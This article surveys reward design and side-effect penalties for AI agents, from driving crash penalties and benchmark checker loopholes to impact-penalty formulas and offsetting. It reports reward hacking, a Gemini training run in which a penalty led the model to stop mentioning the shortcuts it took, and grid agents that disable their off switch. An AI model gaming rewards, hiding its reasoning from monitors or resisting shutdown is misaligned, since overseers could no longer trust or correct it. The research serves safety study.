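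Reward functions worked more often in some layouts than in others. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only on the easy layouts would have had little reason to suspect a problem. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that the designer instead write a separate reward function for each environment and use an algorithm to estimate the common goal behind them.

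The 30 participants cost $1,200 before bonuses and produced 14 reward functions that worked in every layout, or roughly $86 per working function. Each participant only had to choose four numbers for a goal that somebody else had already stated, with no side effects to think of. Professional time would cost more. The estimate also excludes the cost of the test that separated the 14 from the other 16, which relied on a correct answer that a designer with a real task doesn't have.

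Booth and colleagues also found that the work of designing a reward function may not carry over to a new agent. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did far better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. A designer who switches to a different learning algorithm may therefore have to revise and test the reward function again.

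An hour in a toy world is a harsh test, and people with months to work might do better. The driving papers give some evidence on whether they do.

### The price of a crash

Knox and colleagues checked whether published reward functions give a higher score to a car that stays parked or to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could work out the answer for nine papers, and in seven of them the car that crashed scored higher.

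For the two that passed, and for the rest, they then calculated how many kilometres a car must drive per collision before the reward function prefers driving to staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where this hardly matters.)

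Such a weight is easy to get wrong. For example, a completed trip might earn 100 points, a parked car 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway 50 minus a penalty.

| Penalty for a crash | Score of the crashed trip | Completed trips needed per crash for driving to beat parking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | none |
| 150 | −100 | more than 1 |
| 1,050 | −1,000 | more than 10 |
| 10,000,050 | −10,000,000 | more than 100,000 |

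If a designer gives a self-driving car a reward of 100 for each good trip and a penalty of 150 for each crash, a car that crashes on almost 40% of its trips still scores higher than one that stays parked and scores zero. To require at least 100,000 good trips for each crash, the designer has to set the penalty at 10 million, which looks absurd next to a reward of 100.

Designers who set the crash penalty by trial and error tend to set it too low. A car that has barely learned to steer crashes all the time, so under a huge penalty it may learn not to move. The designer sees that the car isn't moving and lowers the penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. But the designer still needs to know the true value, and can't learn it by watching a half-trained car.

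Trial and error does remove flaws that designers can see. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the one in the boat race in the driving papers, and they suspect that designers had already caught them this way. They still found wrong weights and missing features. They say a driving reward should cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and various effects on everyone outside the car. The weights also depend on whose interests count, which can differ between regions and manufacturers, so one finished reward function may not be enough.

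### Checkers for software agents

Developers of language-model agents, which carry out tasks in software on a user's behalf, do similar work when they write checkers. A checker is a program that tests from the result whether the agent completed the task. Its output counts towards a benchmark score and can serve as the reward in training.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests how well the checkers of two benchmarks notice side effects. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets office tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform that the agent uses through a web browser. Abrich took correct runs and planted an error in each. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, while others completed the task and then changed something nobody had asked for. A separate check of the stored data showed whether the harm had occurred.

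| Planted error | AppWorld: runs tested | AppWorld: wrongly passed | WorkArena: runs tested | WorkArena: wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

All 42 errors that the checkers missed were unrequested changes. AppWorld's checkers missed the planted change in 6 of 48 runs, but this understates how often they fail. In 33 of the 48 runs, the planted change (a repeat of the agent's last action) added nothing that the data check could count. The checkers missed the change in 6 of the other 15 runs.

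In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent one of them twice. The checker looked at which database tables had changed, confirmed that no older request had been altered or deleted, and matched each new request to a person and an amount. It missed the duplicate because it never counted the requests, and the duplicate matched the same person as the original. The other loophole let an agent add the same song to a queue twice.

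WorkArena has a check for side effects. When an agent fills in a form, a script on the page monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a flag if one of them changes. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually wipes the flag before the checker reads it. When the checker also ran after every entry, it caught the extra entry whenever the agent made it first or made it last in a drop-down menu. It still missed all eight cases in which the agent filled in a text field or a link to another record last. Abrich thinks this is because the browser reports a change to such a field only once the user moves on from it, and in these runs the next click submitted the form.

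These results can't be read as failure rates, because Abrich designed the edits to target likely gaps after reading the checkers' code, and because 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. But a similar test that Abrich cites also found gaps. Across three benchmarks, the official checkers caught 100 of 110 harmful changes to the final data, and the ten they missed were all outside the task.

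### What the repair took

The AppWorld repair added one assertion for each kind of task to require the right number of new requests or songs. The repaired checkers rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. For WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page, and the repaired checker rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Finding the gaps took far more work than closing them. Abrich used 216 AppWorld runs with planted errors to find two missing assertions, and each benchmark needed its own code to make the edits and inspect the data. AppWorld's developers already knew about the problem, since their guide for task authors recommends counting, but someone still had to apply that advice to every task.

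The new AppWorld checkers also catch only the side effects they were written to detect. Abrich ran them on 13 older agent runs that had passed the original tests. In one run, the agent had queued the songs but also started playing music, which nobody had asked for, and both versions of the checker passed the run.

Three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes three variants of the dinner task, and all three methods give a run with a duplicate request the same reward as a correct run. This wouldn't teach an agent to send duplicates, but it wouldn't discourage them either. In AppWorld's own test runs, 249 created a payment request and 29 of those made the same request twice, though only six left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, nine of them at least partly because a checker did count the requests. Nobody has yet shown an agent learning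 to exploit a reward that ignores duplicates.

### A penalty on the wrong text

An added term can also cause new problems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty instead gave the model a reason not to mention them.

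*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

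In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway. The run was also small and not part of any product.

This failure is hard to notice for a designer working by trial and error. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the easiest ways to find out what it has been doing, and the penalty looked successful from the reasoning. The designer would have moved on while the problem remained and had become harder to detect.

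### Letting a language model write the reward

Much of this work is programming, which language models are good at. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic among others, compares systems in which a language model replaces the designer. The model receives a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions. It then receives the results of agents trained on those functions and revises the best one.

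In one run, a system called Eureka had to find a reward function for teaching a robot arm to press a button. Its language model wrote eight candidates, and the system trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function and showed the model how the value of each part of it had changed during training, so that the model could write a better version. A full search in the study's main experiment took 40 such training runs. The study reports that rewards written this way typically score far higher on the usual measures than those written by people.

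But people wrote the benchmark's scores. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether they had done the task and whether they had done it as expected. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed about instead of walking or crawling. In a simulated care task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

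Two raters who helped run the study are a weak basis for fine distinctions, but a larger panel isn't needed to see that the arm's behavior is objectionable. The simulator included a separate measure of what patients prefer, and the robot did poorly on it. Somebody had anticipated the harm, but this measure wasn't part of the main score.

The study found diminishing returns from extra rounds of revision, which it attributes to the language model mostly adjusting the weights of existing terms and making few structural changes. If so, a feature missing from the first draft may well stay missing. Human designers in the eight driving papers did much the same, mostly tuning weights and revising the list of features when something looked wrong.

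Some systems replace the benchmark score with a model that watches the agent on video, which helps with visible faults. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot can earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag behind. In the ROOT system, a video model describes what is wrong with each attempt, and a language model uses the description to decide which earlier reward function to go back to and what to change. A video model also marked how well the behaviour matched the request, and the average over seven tasks was 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best earlier method. Human judges preferred the new system's results in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than one would expect from the marks. The gait was part of the request, so this is progress on requirements the user stated rather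 than on ones left unstated.

Video cannot show everything a designer cares about. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had done its task correlated strongly with the benchmark when the robot handled objects on a table (0.78) but only weakly in the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like the force of contact. The researchers expect a video model to have the same problem unless it also receives the measurements.

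Judging software agents has a similar weakness. Abrich cites a test in which language models reviewed recordings of agents at work, including 232 runs with a harmful side effect. The best model on those runs identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them. Krentsel and colleagues say that adding reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. They expect human judgement to become the scarce resource as the writing itself takes less effort.

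A language model might be more useful for finding gaps than for judging runs. Abrich suggests having one read a checker's code and plant errors. An ordinary program would then confirm from the stored data which errors did harm. Each gap would still need its own repair. Abrich also suggests a single check that compares all the final data with what a correct run would have left. This would catch the duplicate request, the extra field and the music without naming any of them. The designer would have to list legitimate differences, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with more than one right result.

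## Can a general penalty for disturbance replace the list of things to avoid?

An impact penalty builds the idea behind Abrich's single check of the final data into the reward function. The designer specifies the task as usual and adds one term that subtracts points whenever the agent disturbs anything in its surroundings. If the same term worked for every task, the designer would pay for it only once. In the example of the 10,000 harms, the separate terms cost $500,000, so a penalty that covered all of them would be worth buying for anything less than that.

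Lindner and colleagues write most proposals of this kind in the form

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b),

where R_spec is the reward the designer has specified and s is the current state. The baseline b is the state with which the designer compares s, and the deviation measure d is a formula for how far apart the two are. The scale factor λ sets how many points the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

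A penalty, unlike a ban, still lets the agent make changes that its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid the agent to break the eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh its loss.

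### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which works well as long as nothing else is changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't help it get there faster. But the agent is penalized when the world differs from its starting state, and eating the sushi would change that state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. Researchers call this *interference*, because the agent prevents a change it had no part in causing.

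The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent loses no points for letting it happen. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In the sushi grid, agents with either of these baselines left the dish alone and performed almost perfectly.

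| Baseline | What the designer compares the world with | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | Can reward offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Misses delayed effects unless the agent also simulates the future |

### Measuring the deviation

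For example, a robot might be in a three-by-three room with a box on the centre square. The robot can push the box but not pull it. It can push the box against any wall, but then it cannot get behind the box to push it back. It can only slide the box along the wall into a corner, where the box stays for good. Counting the square it is already on, the box can therefore reach nine squares from the centre, three from the middle of a wall, and one from a corner.

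The robot's task is to clear the centre square. It can leave the box against a wall or in a corner, and most people would prefer the wall, since the robot can still move the box from there.

Some early methods measured deviation by *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. The reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y), is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get there and 0 if it cannot get there. The robot cannot return the box to the centre from a wall or from a corner, so the deviation is 1 in both cases and the penalty gives it no reason to prefer the wall. For the same reason, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

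*Relative reachability*, the measure Krakovna and colleagues introduced, averages the loss over every state x:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. *Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with N auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

d = (1/N) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most that an agent pursuing goal i could earn from state s. This formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

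The *future-task reward*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a bonus instead of a penalty. It rests on the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want another job done later in the same place, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The bonus is the reward the agent could expect on a future task drawn at random. If actions have certain outcomes, it is proportional to

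Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps it would take from the current state, and nᵢ′ is the number from the baseline. Taking the larger number means that the agent earns nothing extra for being better placed than if it had done nothing.

In the room example, γ is 0.9, only pushes count as steps, and the box's goal is equally likely to be any of the nine squares.

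| Measure | Box still in the centre | Against a wall | In a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Future-task reward (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The 0.59 comes from adding up what the robot loses by pushing the box against one wall. It can no longer put the box in the centre (1), against the other three walls (0.9 each) or in the two far corners (0.81 each). These losses total 5.32, which is 0.59 when divided by nine. The attainable utility figure is a little higher because it also counts the three squares that are now closer. The future-task reward falls by 0.59 and 0.78, the same as the relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues show that these two methods always give the same incentives when outcomes are certain.

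A measure of disturbance can count only losses of ability, or it can count gains too. In a grid where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but left it alone when the measure also counted gains. However, penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018.

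The 2020 paper also gave designers a test for interference. The designer removes the task reward, leaving only the bonus, and checks whether any behaviour earns more than the default course of action. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. For example, suppose the world will drift irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent holds it in state 0. A future-task bonus without a baseline rewards holding it there whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1), where F(s) is the probability that people will want state s. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent interferes unless people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

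### What happened in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in the sushi grid and in four grids where the quickest route causes damage. One has a vase in the way. In another, a box blocks the route, and the agent can push it down into a corner or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists 45 visible points for the corner and 43 for the detour in this grid, but the corner scores only 35 once the harm is counted. Of the last two grids, one has two coins to collect and two boxes, and the other has three of each. The agent can ruin the boxes by pushing them against walls.

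The table gives the average number of incidents per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two boxes: side effects | Three boxes: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
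| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent receives the reversibility reward for being able to return to the starting state. This reward protected the vase but was useless wherever the task required an irreversible step. For example, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it loses the reward on its first coin, and the reward no longer discourages it from ruining the boxes.

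The exact future-task method caused no side effects in any grid where it could run, although nobody had listed vases or boxes as things to avoid. It ran out of memory on the grid with three boxes, which is still tiny. The learned version estimates the values with a small neural network. It left 12% of the side effects in the vase grid, 22% in the box grid, 27% with two boxes and 35% with three. Four grids are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no evidence that the approximation improves as the world gets bigger.

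### A larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green patterns nearby, and the researchers scored side effects by how much these patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

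The penalty used a single auxiliary reward function that nobody had chosen. The agent took 100,000 random steps, and a neural network learned to compress each resulting image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The penalty for an action was how much it changed the amount of this reward the agent could collect, compared with doing nothing for one step.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward |
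|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

This is the best evidence that a general penalty can save work. The designer supplied no information about green cells, and the researchers tuned the settings on the first task and reused them on the other three. Most of the extra work was computing, with each trial taking about 8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 6. But between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained, and the researchers tested the agents on the levels used in training.

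Turner and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the two static tasks where their other penalty had left most of the damage, this crude rule prevented more of it, though the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing by themselves, the rule failed, and the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

### A safe default

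Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a highway it probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline is especially bad for the car because it keeps comparing the car's behaviour with a crash that is about to happen. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that, on a winding road, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Measuring inaction from the moment the agent took over doesn't help if the car was already moving.

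Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want the baseline to represent whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be safe. The car example supports their view, because an agent that has started driving is responsible for what happens when it stops steering.

A designer could make following the road the default instead. But someone who understands driving would have to write that policy, and someone else would have to write another for a power station, so the penalty would no longer work for every task without extra work. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, measuring harm against any reference policy the designer supplies and then searching for a policy that does less harm. This suits an organisation that already has a tolerable way of doing the job, but any harm the old way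 caused becomes part of the standard for judging new policies.

Some environments are also so sensitive that almost any action leads to a different state from the baseline. An agent that moves about outdoors changes the details of the weather, which doesn't matter unless it causes a hurricane. If the penalty's weight λ is large, the agent stays still to avoid changing the weather, but if λ is small, the penalty may be too weak to prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss describing the world more coarsely to leave out such details, but the designer then has to decide which ones to leave out.

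### Future tasks and features

In a small grid, the designer can count every state as a possible future goal. Relative reachability compares pairs of states, so 1,000 states make a million pairs, and in a much larger environment somebody has to choose a sample. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that attainable utility and the future-task reward need a specification of what the agent might have to do later.

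The choice matters because the formulas give every goal the same weight unless the designer sets different weights. In the nine-square room, the owner may care only that the box doesn't block the door, but the penalty treats the other eight squares as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states and learning the weights from human feedback, which brings back some of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

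The SafeLife result suggests that the choice of auxiliary functions may matter less than this. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things lowers the value of a state for almost any goal, but they could not explain why adding more auxiliary functions made the results worse. Their network also learned from images of the whole scene, in which the green patterns were visible. By contrast, an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person changes very little that it can observe, and can still do nearly everything it could do before.

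### The scale factor

Suppose the robot in the nine-square room earns 10 points for leaving the box against a wall and 12 for leaving it in a corner, because the corner route is shorter. We subtract the relative reachability penalty once, at the end.

| λ | Points for the wall | Points for the corner | Points for doing nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 0 | corner |
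| 10 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0 | corner |
| 13 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0 | wall |
| 30 | −7.7 | −11.4 | 0 | nothing |

The penalty achieves what the designer wants only if λ is between about 10.5 and 16.9. The 2018 and 2020 papers both searched over values such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, which would have missed this range. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. The SafeLife agent also stopped moving when λ was too high.

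The designer also has to recognise a good value of λ. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose the λ that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. This works for comparing methods, but a designer with a real task has no such measure. Two years later they chose the highest λ at which the agent still completed its task. That rule needs no hidden measure, and it would find the wall in the nine-square room if the steps were small enough.

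*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a term based on attainable utility strictly above the task reward, which removes the need for λ to weigh the two against each other. But if leaving the eggs whole always comes first, no reward for making an omelette can justify breaking them.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ change while the agent works. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of harm, α. After each action, an algorithm observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and updates the scale factor:

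new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where η is a step size. With α at 10% and η at 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The scale factor therefore holds steady when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually settles at or below α, provided that the default action is always harmless and the algorithm sees the loss after every step.

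A test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Five small language models scored each possible action, and the penalty for an action grew with the difference between its scores and those of the default action.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
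| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

A target rate is much easier to choose than a value for λ. But the algorithm can learn from a violation only if something detects it. Here, a language model labelled the actions using the benchmark's 13 categories of ethical violation, so the method still relied on a list of things to avoid. The games have no do-nothing action, so the default was the action with the fewest violations according to the same labels. Since λ rises only after harm has occurred, Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

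### Which changes are bad

A penalty on the size of a change can also steer the agent towards the wrong change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for production and loses some for every kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a smaller amount of poison, so the controller chooses the second. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because raising it eventually makes the controller shut the plant down but never makes it prefer the oxygen reaction. The same penalty would discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

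*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in an experiment. The grid environment is based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and in one layout a vat with a person inside blocks its way. Without a side-effect penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past, and so rescued the person, in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, it smashed the vat and rescued the person in only 0.3%.

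Tong and colleagues fixed this by adding another term, which uses the agent's own experience of getting stuck in a vat to estimate how bad the person's situation is. This raised the rescue rate back to 99.8%, and the agent still spared an empty vat 99.2% of the time. The general penalty was useful only after someone had recognised that people matter more than vats and built that into the reward.

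Deciding whether a change can be undone takes a lot of judgement, even though it looks more objective than deciding whether the change is bad. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that software agents use into five classes, from tools that only read data to tools whose effects nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system and settled on 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The differences often depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, or on who had the authority to reverse it. Because the new ratings come from one reviewer, they cannot establish which labels were right.

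Waghmare and Sufi also found this problem with the starting-state baseline in ordinary office work. Restoring a file to the copy saved before the agent's edit erased whatever a colleague had written since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could destroy a row that someone else had added, even though the database would look just as it did at the start.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) is about the cost of undoing an action. A shopping agent can add an item to the cart without approval, because removing it is easy, but may need a person's approval to place an order that would be expensive to return. The designer has to set the cost above which the agent must ask.

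Another approach is to list what the agent may change and count everything else as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Across 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made a change outside the permitted set. In many of these runs, the agent should have asked what the user meant, and the figure was 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks. A list of permissions is usually much shorter than a list of harms, but each task needs its own, because permission to move one meeting doesn't cover cancelling the whole series.

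In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) went back to penalising particular actions, such as deleting a directory or calling someone outside business hours. They argue that a program can reliably detect a bad move even where it cannot measure progress. On a set of command-line tasks, their penalties cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode with no clear change in the success rate, which was only about 10% with or without them. When they trained an agent on a penalty with no reward for the task, it stopped completing tasks altogether, much as the robot in the nine-square room does nothing when λ is 30. The rules still have to come from someone who knows which commands are destructive and when people don't want to be called.

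## Why would a designer have to list a task's good consequences too?

An impact penalty is meant to save the designer from listing harms, but the designer may then have to list the task's good consequences. The penalty can apply to those too, and unless the reward function offsets it, the agent may score higher by finishing the task, collecting its reward and then undoing the result.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its far end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An agent with no impact penalty nearly always took the vase off and left it there. With most of the penalties that used the inaction baseline (the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing), the agent took the vase off, collected the points, then walked around the vase and pushed it back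 onto the belt.

This is offsetting, which an early account from the Future of Life Institute calls "overcompensation". The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for deviating from it as long as the vase stays intact. Once the agent has its 50 points, it can stop the penalty by letting the vase break.

### Why no penalty weight helps

Suppose the agent earns a single reward of 1 for the rescue and loses p points for every step in which the world differs from the baseline. Ignoring discounting, it earns 1 − pn if it keeps the vase safe for the remaining n steps, and 1 − pk if it puts the vase back so that the difference lasts only k steps. Since k is smaller than n, the agent earns more by undoing the rescue for any positive p. When n is 20 and k is 3, for example, it earns 1 − 20p for keeping the vase safe and 1 − 3p for putting it back.

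| Penalty p per step | Rescue and keep | Rescue and undo | Do nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | keep or undo |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0 | undo |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | undo |
| 0.4 | −7.00 | −0.20 | 0 | nothing |

In the nine-square room, a careful designer could find a scale factor that made the robot leave the box against the wall. Here, no scale factor keeps the vase from breaking. With a small penalty, the agent rescues the vase but then puts it back, and once p exceeds one third, the agent never touches it.

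If the agent loses c points for the effort of putting the vase back, it leaves the vase where it is as long as p(n − k) is less than c. With p at 0.01 and 20 steps to go, undoing the rescue saves only 0.17 points, so an effort penalty of 0.2 would be enough to prevent it. But an agent that runs for 1,000 steps would save 9.97 points, so the same penalty would be too small.

### Which measures cause it

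These sums work only if p is positive, which depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight combinations with the inaction baseline. "Discounted" means that a state counts for less the longer the agent takes to reach it, and "undiscounted" means that it matters only whether the agent can reach the state.

| Deviation measure | What it counts | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
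| Unreachability | difficulty of reaching the baseline | put back | kept |
| Relative reachability | losses only | put back | kept |
| Relative reachability | gains and losses | put back | put back |
| Attainable utility | losses only | sometimes kept | not tested |
| Attainable utility | gains and losses | put back | not tested |

The vase survived when the rescue cost nothing. An agent holding an intact vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options, and an undiscounted measure that counts only losses comes out at zero. Discounting changes this because breaking the vase takes time. If it takes five steps, discounted unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05 per step, and any positive amount is enough. If the measure also counts gains, the rescue is a large deviation, because it opens up every state in which the vase is whole. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*,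 a summary of these DeepMind experiments, gives this as the reason why relative reachability led to offsetting even without discounting. (Krakovna and colleagues put the one unclear result, for attainable utility, down to an agent that had probably not finished learning.)

A designer might therefore choose undiscounted relative reachability, which counts only losses, and not worry about offsetting. One drawback is that agents with loss-only measures and the inaction baseline disabled their off switch. Another arises when the agent saves a person, because people use things up. If a patient who would have died recovers and eats a dish of sushi, every state containing that dish becomes permanently unreachable, whereas in the baseline the dish would still exist. The measure therefore penalizes the agent for the patient's meal, though not for the cure itself.

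### When undoing is right

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed the incentive to undo the task's good effects by changing the baseline. They describe a robot that rescues things people have thrown away by mistake. With the inaction baseline, it might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. They proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, under which taking the vase off the belt incurs the penalty p only once. From the next step on, the vase would stay safely on the floor even if the robot did nothing, so keeping it there yields a total of 1 − p however long the episode lasts. Putting it back on the belt would be a new deviation, and a measure that counts gains and losses equally would penalize it too, reducing the total to about 1 − 2p.

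Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline protected the vase. Tong and colleagues chose the same baseline for their 2025 experiments with the water vat because it never penalises doing nothing or penalises the same action more than once.

The weakness of the stepwise baseline is that it misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent now did nothing, so the agent is not penalized.

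Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. Disabling the switch at once makes all 250 available, while waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these values, 1 point, even though the action makes a difference of 250 points compared with letting the shutdown happen. The version of their agent that compared acting with waiting one step failed the off-switch test.

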